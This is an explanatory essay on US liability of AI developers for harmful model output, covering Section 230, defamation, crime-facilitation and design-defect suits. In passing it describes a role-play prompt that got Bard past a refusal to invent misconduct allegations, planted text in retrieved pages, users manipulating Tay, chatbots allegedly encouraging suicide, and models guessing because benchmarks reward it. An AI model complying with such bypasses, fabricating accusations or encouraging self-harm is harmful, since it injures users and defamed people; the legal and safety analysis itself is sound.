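# Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley on who is liable when generative AI produces harmful speech

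## The question the article asks, and the law and technology behind it

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), by Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, is a law review article on whether US law makes AI companies liable for harmful text their models generate. Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, where Tatsunori Hashimoto teaches computer science. Peter Henderson had a Stanford law degree and was finishing a computer science doctorate when Stanford HAI published Henderson's summary for general readers, *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023). The article starts at page 589 of volume 3 of the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. Stanford's web page lists it at pages 489 to 588, apparently by mistake, since another article starts at page 489.

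According to Columbia Journalism Review, in March 2023 Volokh asked ChatGPT about some newsworthy people. One answer described a fictitious guilty plea to wire fraud and supported it with an invented Reuters quotation. Others falsely reported that several law professors had been accused of sexual harassment. Volokh then gathered legal experts for an online symposium on AI and free speech.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley approached the same problem through red teaming, in which engineers try to make a model produce harmful output so that they can fix the fault. By 2023 red teams routinely looked for output such as false accusations, hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and help with weapons. Henderson and colleagues asked whether any of this creates legal risk for the developer, meaning the company that builds or runs the model. If it does, the developer has a financial reason to invest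 in safety. Some of this output is probably lawful, since offensive language, for instance, often breaks no law.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley first ask whether the developer is immune under Section 230, the 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If the developer has no immunity, they ask what the particular legal rule requires for liability and whether the developer's conduct meets it. The way the system works affects both steps, so the article spends some eighteen pages on machine learning.

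A table in the article pairs six kinds of red-team finding with the law each might engage and with existing cases:

| Type of output | Possible legal regime | Related cases |
|---|---|---|
| False, damaging information about a person | Defamation | *Walters v. OpenAI*, *Battle v. Microsoft* |
| Recruiting someone for a terrorist act | Justice Against Sponsors of Terrorism Act | *Gonzalez v. Google*, *Twitter v. Taamneh* |
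| False immigration information that leads someone to overstay a visa | Federal human smuggling laws | *United States v. Hansen* |
| Detailed help with hurting people or building weapons | Wrongful death, personal injury, aiding and abetting murder | *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* |
| Instructions for laundering money | Counselling violations of the tax laws | *United States v. Freeman* |
| Assurance that a dangerous product or activity is safe | Negligent or conscious misrepresentation leading to injury | *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, *Randi W. v. Muroc* |

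Only *Walters* and *Battle* concern text from a generative model. The other cases involve individuals, publishers, school districts and social media companies, so Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue mostly by analogy, considering whether a human who wrote the same thing would be liable.

Henderson and colleagues choose three regimes from this table to study in depth: defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct (speech that loses First Amendment protection because it helps to cause or threatens some other illegal act), and wrongful death. They expressly set aside privacy, consumer protection, discrimination law and product liability, which is the liability of makers and sellers for injury caused by a defective product. People still often describe the article as covering product liability, which later plaintiffs have relied on heavily. Henderson and colleagues also leave out AI agents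 that act in the world, such as by distributing malware, because that is conduct and not speech.

### Why a model produces false accusations

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To answer a question, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. This procedure doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true. Suppose a user asks what Person A was accused of. For most people the right answer is "nothing", but people rarely write that down. In ordinary writing, an accusation usually follows such a question, so an accusation is a likely continuation even if Person A was never accused of anything.

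Models tend to get facts about famous people right. Richard Nixon's misconduct, for example, appears often in the training data, so a model can reproduce the facts reliably. There is less data on lesser-known people, so the model falls back on what Henderson and colleagues call a "best guess", meaning a statistical correlation rather than a guess like a human's.

The authors used Lemley as a test case. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, falsely claimed that he had been accused of misappropriating trade secrets and found liable. The authors think this may be because Lemley writes academic articles about trade secrets. His name and the topic appear together in the training data, so a sentence linking them is plausible even if it wrongly describes him as an offender. False reports of this kind also look real because the model imitates news reporting, including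 by inventing quotations and attributing them to reputable newspapers.

GPT-4 did not generate the accusation. It may have had better information about Lemley. A footnote in the article suggests another possible reason, which is that more capable models may be better at learning from a few training examples which kinds of question to decline. OpenAI was also changing the models' behaviour often, so a prompt that drew a harmful answer one day could fail to do so the next. Either way, the comparison showed in 2023 that developers had at least some power to reduce the fault, which matters when a court asks what a careful developer would have done.

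The article insists that bad inputs are not the cause. Later theory supports it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a training set with no errors in it at all and prove that a well-trained model will still make them. They compare generating text with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors, and label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is then tied to how often this sorting goes wrong:

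error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training data at that threshold, and ordinary training keeps it small. The middle term is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the sorting error, and arbitrary facts have no pattern to sort by. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong immediately after that training. Whether an obscure professor has ever been sued seems to be the same kind of fact.

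In a small test much like Lemley's, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation and got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. They argue that such errors survive later training because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that false continuations can become more probable than true ones when the true facts are rare in the training data or inconsistently expressed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies another cause, human raters' preference for answers that agree with them, and cites a 2024 proof that no language model can avoid these errors on every possible input. If the errors cannot be eliminated, a legal rule that demands perfection amounts to a ban on deploying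 the models.

### The designs

Henderson and colleagues call the simplest system a baseline model. It is trained on a snapshot of the internet and other documents, with only light filtering. Their examples were GPT-2, the original GPT-3 and Llama. No company could vet that much text by hand, and one popular dataset included material from a website that encouraged suicide. Training a baseline model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but also more likely to comply with harmful ones.

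Extractive systems, at the other end, answer only with verbatim quotations from existing sources. Google's "featured snippets", the highlighted passages above some search results, worked this way. These systems cannot make up quotations, but they can quote the wrong passage. In one case the authors verified, a search for what to do when someone has a seizure returned a medical site's list of what *not* to do, presented as the answer. Google has since fixed the error.

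Retrieval-augmented generation sits between the two. The software runs a search and gives the model the documents it finds, and the model writes its own answer from them. As of 2023, some studies had found that this reduced fabrications. But Liu, Zhang and Liang, whom the article cites, found that in generative search engines, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The model can still add a claim that appears in none of the documents, and a footnote next to it makes the claim look better sourced than it is. Malicious websites could also plant text that changed the model's behaviour.

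Human feedback training changes the model itself, using example answers or ratings from people, often the company's own contractors. In OpenAI's 2023 version, workers wrote good answers for the model to imitate, and then people rated its conversations so that further training could favour the better-rated ones. This made models more accurate and more inclined to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals were not dependable. Google's Bard, which relied on a related technique that labels training text as harmful or clean, declined to answer a plain question about what Henderson was accused of. When the same question followed an instruction to act as a great private investigator, Bard produced detailed, false allegations of academic misconduct. Training a model to write only nice things about people would reduce the risk of defamation suits, but it would also conceal a great deal of true and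 important information.

Output filters work later, when the model is answering a user. A second model may flag toxic language, as moderation software does on social media, or the first model may revise its own draft. Other tools try to check facts or citations. Toxic wording is easier to catch than a politely worded false accusation, which can only be caught by checking the facts, and automated fact-checking in 2023 had inconsistent results. Repeated revision also cost money and kept users waiting.

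The last design has the model decline to answer when it is unsure. This directly addresses the Lemley problem, but it requires a model whose confidence tracks its accuracy, which was an unsolved research problem in 2023. OpenAI's tests on GPT-4 showed that human feedback training weakened the match between confidence and accuracy. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did not help much either. In one study, answers that a model had to give with "100%" certainty were among the least accurate.

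Models still guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra does so 59% of the time, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure comes from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which deducts points for wrong guesses and so removes the reward for guessing that Kalai and colleagues blamed. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the benchmark's top score in late October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

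### What the developer must have known

Most rules about harmful speech also hold defendants liable only if they had a certain state of mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*. The least blameworthy is negligence, where the defendant should have known of the danger and did not take reasonable care. Next is recklessness, where the defendant was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, followed by knowledge and then purpose, where the defendant wanted the result. Strict liability requires no fault. Courts sometimes apply it to defective products but almost never to speech; the one exception the article names is aeronautical charts.

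Public figures suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Spite is not required, and recklessness, the second rung, is enough. A private person can generally win by proving negligence. Rules on speech that helps a crime tend to require a mental state near the top. Volokh explained on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy that where the law covers only purposeful distribution of such material, a company is not liable unless the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crimes.

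A model has no state of mind, and nobody can collect damages from it, so courts will look to the company and have to decide what it must have known. Every developer knows that its model sometimes generates falsehoods about people, so all of them would meet a standard that required only general knowledge. But almost none knows, before a complaint arrives, that its model will falsely accuse a particular Brian Lee, the article's recurring example of a victim, of robbery. If the law requires knowledge of the particular error, most developers will lack it most of the time, because the model writes each answer afresh.

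Henderson and colleagues expected courts to lean towards requiring knowledge of a specific falsehood, at least for actual malice. Courts in defamation cases had usually looked for such knowledge or for wilful blindness, meaning that the defendant believed the statement was probably false and deliberately avoided confirming it. Copyright courts had likewise asked whether a website knew of specific infringements, and general awareness that users were infringing was not enough. On this view, a company may be liable if it learns that its model keeps repeating one false statement and does nothing, but may not be if it knows only that the model tends to make false statements. Henderson and colleagues called the question unsettled, and their proposal would avoid it for defamation by judging the system's design instead.

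Red teaming tests a model to find out what it will do. A developer that tests for false accusations and trains against them lowers the chance of harm, and if the standard is negligence, good testing is evidence of reasonable care. But if liability depends on knowledge, the same test results could show that the company knew its model could generate that type of harm, while a developer that never tested would have no such results for a plaintiff to find.

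## Whether Section 230 protects text written by a model

Section 230(c)(1) protects a defendant only if it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the lawsuit treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of some information, and that information comes from "another information content provider", meaning someone other than the defendant.

Chatbot developers should have little trouble meeting the first condition. The statute covers any service that gives multiple users access to a computer server, and Henderson and colleagues think this almost certainly includes a model that people use online. A model running entirely on someone's own laptop might not qualify, though the developer could fix that by having the model contact a server for something trivial, such as the time. The second condition is met whenever the complaint is about what the text says, as in a libel suit. Some claims about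 a product's design don't meet it, such as the claim that Snapchat designed a "speed filter" to encourage speeding.

The dispute is over the word "another" in Section 230's protection for information provided by "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If a user and a company both helped create a text, both provided it, and the company cannot claim immunity by pointing to the user's part.

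The model itself does not fit the definition of the other provider, which covers only a "person or entity". Henderson and colleagues note that an AI system is neither. Treating the model as the provider has some appeal because a developer cannot predict every answer, as Brown (2026) points out in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*. But Volokh objects that if the model were the speaker and the company were immune, a libelled person would have nobody to sue. The remaining candidates are those whose words went into the system: the people who wrote the training data, the websites it retrieved and the user who typed the prompt.

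### Material contribution

Every website contributes something to what its users post, even if only the layout, so courts needed a narrower test than "in part". They ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The website matched people looking for rooms. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from answers the company had written, and the plaintiffs said this broke housing discrimination law. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the company for those questions and answers, but did protect it for a box in which users could type whatever they liked.

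In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), a locksmith with a bad review argued that Yelp's star rating made the company a co-author. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the stars only reflected users' scores and Yelp had added nothing that made the review defamatory. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley sued over a Google search snippet that placed his name next to words about indecency with a child. A legal digest had listed his unrelated case directly after a child indecency case, and Google's software had cut the text so that the two seemed connected. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google because all the words came from the other site.

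By this test, a baseline model will usually get no protection because it composes its own sentences. Henderson and colleagues allow for exceptions when a model reproduces its training data word for word or repeats what the user supplied. For example, if someone pastes in a false accusation and asks for a tidier version, the accusation came from that person. A company that only hosts somebody else's model, as Hugging Face did with its chat service, is probably immune even if the model's maker is not.

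Extractive systems have the best case for immunity because they resemble the snippets in *O'Kroley*. The seizure search is harder. Every word of the dangerous answer came from the medical site, but Henderson and colleagues think a court might still refuse immunity because Google's software reversed the meaning, and that reversal is what would hurt someone. *O'Kroley* complicates their argument, since the harm in that case also came entirely from where the software cut the text. A court could distinguish the two because putting two entries side by side is less of a change than answering a question with the opposite of what the source advised, but Google's lawyers would certainly cite *O'Kroley*.

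When a model uses retrieval-augmented generation, a court has to work out which parts of the answer came from the retrieved documents. If the false claim is in none of them, the model added it, and a citation beside it doesn't help the developer get Section 230 protection.

The Regional Court of Munich has since dealt with almost exactly this situation. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, falsely connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps after mixing them up with other companies. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that none of the linked pages made the connection. The court called the claims Google's own statements, rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, and issued a temporary injunction. Google said it would appeal. Germany has no Section 230, so the ruling has little bearing on American law,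 but an American court applying the material contribution test would also want to know whether the falsehood existed anywhere before the model wrote it.

Training on human feedback further weakens the developer's claim to immunity. A company that pays contractors to write example answers looks more like a business writing for its own website, which typically gets no immunity. But ratings that ordinary users give without the company's direction might count as third-party content. The law could therefore favor the less safe method, since answers written by trained staff are much safer than whatever the public rewards. In 2016, for example, users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into producing a great deal of abuse.

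### The case for protecting chatbots, and the two simple rules

Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools. As Henderson and colleagues present this view, a model is like a search engine, which Section 230 protects, because both derive text from other people's content, and the model reproduces some of that content verbatim.

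The phrase "derives from" covers too much. Volokh observes that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has come across, and nobody thinks this makes a novelist's work third-party content. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* adds that the "remix" argument should fail whenever a plaintiff can show that the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. By that standard, the argument should fail for an invented accusation.

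Miers no longer defends the remix view. She told Brown that chatbots are tightly controlled systems that express their developers' editorial framing, which makes the developers "at least partial 'creators'" of the output and puts them outside Section 230. She still wants to protect developers in some cases, through a new immunity designed for generative AI. She thinks liability is hard to justify when a user has deliberately bypassed reasonable safeguards.

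Henderson and colleagues reject a rule that protects all generated text, because models so often write something new. They also reject a rule that protects none of it. Justice Gorsuch seemed to lean toward the second rule in 2023, when he treated AI-generated poetry and polemics as unprotected during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, though he was only framing a question. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, told the Washington Post that year that the statute would not protect content ChatGPT creates.

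Excluding generative AI from Section 230 entirely raises two worries. Broad liability could amount to a ban, since no safeguard is perfect, and the exclusion could spread to older services that depend on Section 230. The second worry seems better founded. Without Section 230, a developer can be sued, but the plaintiff still has to prove libel or negligence, and Henderson and colleagues expect most libel plaintiffs to fail to prove that the developer had the required state of mind. The boundary with older services is hard to draw because search engines and social networks now have generative features.

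### Losing protection by correcting the model

Congress wrote Section 230 partly so that online services could moderate their sites without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Henderson and colleagues fear that with generative AI, companies that try to reduce harmful speech will again risk more liability than those that don't. A company whose system copies a website's encouragement of suicide word for word may be immune. If the company trains the system to write something more responsible, the text becomes the company's own, and it may be liable whenever the training fails. The safest legal course could therefore be to quote other people's text unchanged.

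A developer that keeps its model's output closer to its sources to escape libel suits may invite copyright suits from the people it quotes. Section 230 gives no immunity from copyright claims, and a system that relies heavily on particular sources has a weaker claim to fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission.

The perverse incentive matters most for search products. Even on the article's own analysis, an ordinary chatbot has little immunity to lose, because it was already writing new text before anyone corrected it. But there is some evidence that lawyers give the kind of advice the article predicts. In *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring recommends that platforms seeking the strongest immunity avoid prompt design, rewrites and default settings that steer a model's output according to its content. Much safety work consists of such steering.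 The firm also tells clients to document their guardrails against hallucinations, so it is not advising them to give up on accuracy.

The article bases its remedy on Section 230(c)(2), the less famous second half of the provision. This part protects a service that in good faith restricts access to material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", no matter who created the material. Henderson and colleagues would read it to cover the removal of falsehoods. They propose only that a developer who would not otherwise be liable for its system's design should not become liable for trying in good faith to remove false speech.

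Adam Candeub and Volokh read "otherwise objectionable" more narrowly, as covering only the kinds of speech Congress traditionally regulated in telecommunications. Henderson and colleagues answer that the text contains no such limit, and that telecommunications law could in any case regulate defamation. Courts have also tended to resolve doubts about (c)(2) in the company's favour.

Henderson and colleagues concede, however, that (c)(2) may not extend to a generative model whose messages the company has crafted by hand, and they expect courts to stop short of protecting every model. The wording is also a difficulty, because the subsection bars liability "on account of" an action to restrict access to material, whereas someone libelled by a chatbot is suing over a sentence the model wrote. At most, (c)(2) would stop the plaintiff from using the company's clean-up as the reason for holding it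 responsible.

### What courts have decided since 2023

The most useful American ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a Chinese penny stock that scammers had promoted on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the ads impersonated Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, and the investors counted at least 86 variations of these ads. They alleged that the scammers had used three of Meta's advertising tools. Two chose formats or recombined pictures and text that the advertiser had supplied. The third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to produce new text and images.

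In March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for northern California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The ads were unlawful because of their false statements, and the investors had plausibly alleged that Meta's software wrote some of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reprints the part of the opinion that describes a Reuters journalist's test of the tool. The journalist asked for an ad offering 10% weekly returns. The tool produced one and added new lines promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools needed the scammers' inspiration to produce such language, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta".

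This fits the article's analysis closely. Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about the internet, had asked in relation to prompts how the law should treat a user and a model that create something together. *Bouck* gives a partial answer, because the company could still be a provider "in part" even though the user was a criminal who supplied the fraudulent idea. Another judge of the same court had taken a similar view in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), where scammers had impersonated a businessman to sell sham cryptocurrency investments. The allegations there were weaker because they mainly concerned how Meta optimised the ads' appearance.

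Seeborg reached the opposite result the same day in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified fraudulent ads. He held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had chosen the false content and Meta had provided neutral tools for spreading it. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* suggests one way to read *Bouck*, in which Section 230 protects verbatim copying of a user's words or of indexed material but not new model output.

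But *Bouck* is a weak precedent. Seeborg assumed that the allegations were true, as judges must at that stage, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the decision does not bind other courts. In June Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 statute that bars certain state-law suits over false statements connected with securities trading. The investors had overcome Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to write lies that led people to buy shares, but that argument also brought their case under the statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason.

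Part of the March ruling makes the article's worry about incentives look more serious. Meta said that because automated systems had reviewed the ads, it did not know they were fraudulent. Seeborg called this "confounding" and held that a jury could infer actual knowledge from such absurd ads passing review. Tushnet objects in the blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that this penalises Meta for using automated review rather than none.

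Companies do not seem to lose protection for users' posts by moderating them with AI, however. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), the northern California court found that the platform kept its immunity when it used AI moderation. That doesn't help a developer that has corrected its own model, because the model's output is not a user's post.

Henderson and colleagues cited a Pennsylvania trial court's dismissal under Section 230 of *Anderson v. TikTok*, a suit over a child's death after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video. In 2024 the Third Circuit reversed that decision in part, treating TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech even though users had made the videos. Other appeals courts have protected recommendations, and *Suddeth* follows the Ninth Circuit's version of that rule. If *Anderson* is right, though, a chatbot's answer is easier to treat as the company's own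 speech than a recommendation is, because the company's system also wrote the words.

### What developers have argued, and what remains undecided

In several prominent cases, developers have chosen defences other than Section 230. Google's three arguments for dismissing a Delaware libel suit concerned damages, publication and actual malice (Adams, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). When a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over her son's death, they relied on free speech, among other grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). AI Standard of Care, an online guide, reports that Character.AI did not invoke Section 230. In seeking to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI mainly argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that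 ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

This may be tactical, since a company that defends its chatbot's output as protected speech is in an awkward position if it then says that the speech came from somebody else. But developers have not given up the defence altogether. After parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, Semafor called OpenAI's possible use of Section 230 "the big question", and according to press reports, OpenAI raised the statute in its answer that November.

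No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers text a model generates. Volokh is confident that it does not, and he argued this in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the treatment of recent generative products as an issue of first impression.

The Ninth Circuit may now take longer to answer this question. In *California v. Meta*, decided that same month, a panel held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. The company generally has to litigate the case to the end first, and many will settle before then. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that smaller services will suffer most, because much of the value of an immunity is that it ends a case before legal bills grow.

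Congress has not settled the question either. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act to "clarify" that the statute does not apply to generative AI. Henderson and colleagues noted that such a bill could also support the opposite reading, since proposing to exclude AI suggests that existing law might otherwise protect it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

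## Speech that helps a crime or leads to a death

Even where Section 230 does not protect a developer, the First Amendment limits which rules a court may apply, because the harm came from words. But the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to criminal conduct. That exception goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order barring union members from picketing an ice company to make it agree to stop selling to non-union pedlars. Missouri's antitrust law prohibited such an agreement.

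Henderson and colleagues take their definition from Volokh's survey of the later cases. Courts may restrict speech that may cause some other unlawful act, or that threatens such an act by the speaker. That act must be separate from the speech itself, such as a killing or an illegal agreement. A state therefore cannot label a speech "sedition" or "breach of the peace" and then punish it for being part of that offence.

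### Helping someone commit a crime

A user might ask a model for a technical manual on becoming a hitman, then follow it almost exactly to kill someone. A human author of such a manual could be liable. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the plaintiffs sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, for aiding and abetting a killer who had used it to murder three people. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment would not protect Paladin if it had published the book with the specific purpose of helping murderers. The court also found the instructions too detailed to count as abstract advocacy of crime.

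Paladin conceded the hardest point by stipulating that it intended to assist criminals, and the court expected to see such evidence of intent in "only the rarest case". Critics have still attacked the decision, and most courts have refused to find liability on less extreme facts. An AI developer is unlikely to make the same concession, and one that trains its model to refuse requests for help with crimes has good evidence that it intends not to assist criminals.

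Two Supreme Court decisions from 2023 make the plaintiff's task harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of people killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies under a statute that lets victims of terrorism sue those who knowingly assist it. The companies knew in general that ISIS used their sites, but ISIS had used only features open to everyone, and the plaintiffs could not connect the recommendation algorithms to this attack. The Court left open the possibility of liability if a company "consciously and selectively" promoted one terrorist group's content.

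*United States v. Hansen* concerned a man who took nearly $2 million from noncitizens by falsely promising that an "adult adoption" scheme would make them citizens. His victims overstayed their visas while they waited. The Court upheld the federal law against encouraging illegal residence by reading it to cover only purposeful solicitation or facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knew were illegal. Henderson and colleagues think that if an OpenAI chatbot gave an immigrant equally bad advice, the company would be unlikely to be liable under *Hansen* unless its purpose was to give immigrants false information.

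Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley conclude that *Rice* and *Taamneh* will probably exclude liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases". Carelessness is not enough to make a company liable, and general awareness that its model gives advice that helps criminals probably isn't either. A company that was wilfully blind to specific incidents might be at greater risk of liability.

Henderson and colleagues describe two situations that might still lead to liability. In one, a company tells the employees who train its model to make it always do what the user asks, and says nothing about refusing criminal requests. An employee then knowingly makes the model better at helping with crimes. They call this an egregious lapse that will be rare. Even then, a plaintiff could struggle to prove purpose, because an instruction to satisfy every user suggests indifference to crime more than a wish to promote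 it.

In the other situation, outsiders retrain a model to cause harm. One researcher had already trained a model on hate speech from the forum 4chan and set it to post there automatically. If someone did the same with criminal instructions, their choice of training data would be better evidence of purpose, but it would count against them and not the original developer.

### When someone dies

When someone dies, the law sometimes requires only recklessness rather than purpose. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a young woman in Massachusetts pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and, when he hesitated, texted him to go through with it. A court convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the state's highest court confirmed that reckless words can be enough. Recklessness is easier to prove against a developer than purpose, since every developer knows that its model might encourage self-harm. But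 Carter pressured one person whose condition she knew, and Henderson and colleagues doubt that other courts would extend the case to words alone, especially words from an AI system.

There was a possible example by 2023. A Belgian man had died by suicide after talking with a chatbot called Eliza about climate change for six weeks, and his widow said that it had encouraged him. The plaintiff in such a case must prove causation, meaning that the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the two are closely enough linked. The defence will usually point to the dead person's mental health. If a user or third party got round the model's safeguards, the developer can also argue that this person's act was the real cause. A plaintiff suing for negligence can answer that a careful company would have guarded against the manipulation.

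Inaccurate information can also injure or kill people without encouraging them to do anything harmful. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after picking and eating mushrooms that an encyclopedia had described as safe. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to its readers to check their accuracy. California's Supreme Court did recognize a duty in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), where school districts had written glowing references for an administrator who was then hired elsewhere and sexually assaulted a student. The court held that the writer of a reference must not misrepresent the facts when doing so creates a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

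The difference is largely one of duty, the legal obligation to take care towards a particular person. Jane Bambauer, a law professor whom Henderson and colleagues cite, says publishers have won cases partly because nobody owes strangers in general a duty to publish accurate information. A reference, by contrast, describes one man to an employer who will act on it. Chatbots have features of both publishing and giving a reference, since the company does not know the user, but the answer responds to that user's circumstances and people often ask because they intend to act on it. Some courts have also allowed claims for careless misstatements of objective, verifiable facts, so *Winter* may not protect every wrong answer about a drug or a mushroom.

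### Suing over the design

Henderson and colleagues discussed product liability only in a footnote. They wrote that an AI system might conceivably be a product, but that courts had not applied product liability to "pure speech". Since then, plaintiffs have built most of the prominent death suits on product liability, mainly because of the state of mind problem.

In a strict liability claim for defective design, the jury considers the product, not the maker's intentions. In California, for example, a plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. A negligence claim requires only carelessness. Under either theory, the developer's general knowledge that its model sometimes generates dangerous text is good evidence that the danger was foreseeable, though it does almost nothing to prove that the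 developer wanted a crime.

The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical. Lines, represented by Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that brings many of these cases, sued for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. None of these four claims requires proof that anyone at OpenAI intended harm.

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after obsessively using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that the chatbots had abused him emotionally and sexually. Futurism reported that the company, its two founders and Google moved to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds.

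In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims against Google and the founders. She accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) described the free speech defence as rejected "at least for now". Scholars also disagree about whether such output is speech.

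Lawyers have read the product ruling in different ways. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations focused on specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open. Much of the disagreement arises because Conway limited the ruling to claims about the app's design. The ruling also came on a motion to dismiss, before anyone had proved that the app had a defect or that a defect caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, so neither point will be proved in that case.

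### The case against design claims

OpenAI has replied in the California cases that ChatGPT is a "software based service", according to the National Law Review. Product liability law covers products and not services, so that description would defeat the strict liability claims, but not the negligence claims, if a court accepted it. In *K.G.M.*, a recent California case, the judge held that social media platforms are not products, so the jury never considered product liability, but the plaintiffs still won on negligence, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Other California courts have disagreed about whether platforms are products.

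A broader objection is that "design" is only another name for content. Tone (2026) argues this in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, written for FIRE, a free speech advocacy group. A reader injured by an exploding book binding has a product claim, but if a reader is harmed by acting on the book's contents, the alleged defect is an idea. Courts used similar reasoning to reject suits that blamed suicides on Dungeons & Dragons and on an Ozzy Osbourne song. When a family sued Netflix over its suicide drama *13 Reasons Why* and blamed the recommendation algorithm, the court answered that "without the content, there would be no claim."

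One way to test a design claim is to ask whether the plaintiff can describe the missing safeguard without saying which ideas the model should have avoided. Age checks and limits on how long a child can use the app pass easily, while a complaint that the chatbot should not have called life meaningless fails. Many of the safeguards at issue fall in between. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide, his parents allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage. Ending a conversation is a product feature, but the software has to process what is said to determine when to do it.

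Tone also argues that readers can weigh an idea and reject it, whereas a driver cannot inspect a faulty accelerator. Tone accepts that a chatbot differs from a book because it holds an extended conversation, and compares that conversation to advice from a stranger. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a man was not liable for taunting a visitor into a fatal jump, reasoning that an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide for himself. That reasoning does not fit well when the user is 14 or has delusions, and many of the plaintiffs describe users like these.

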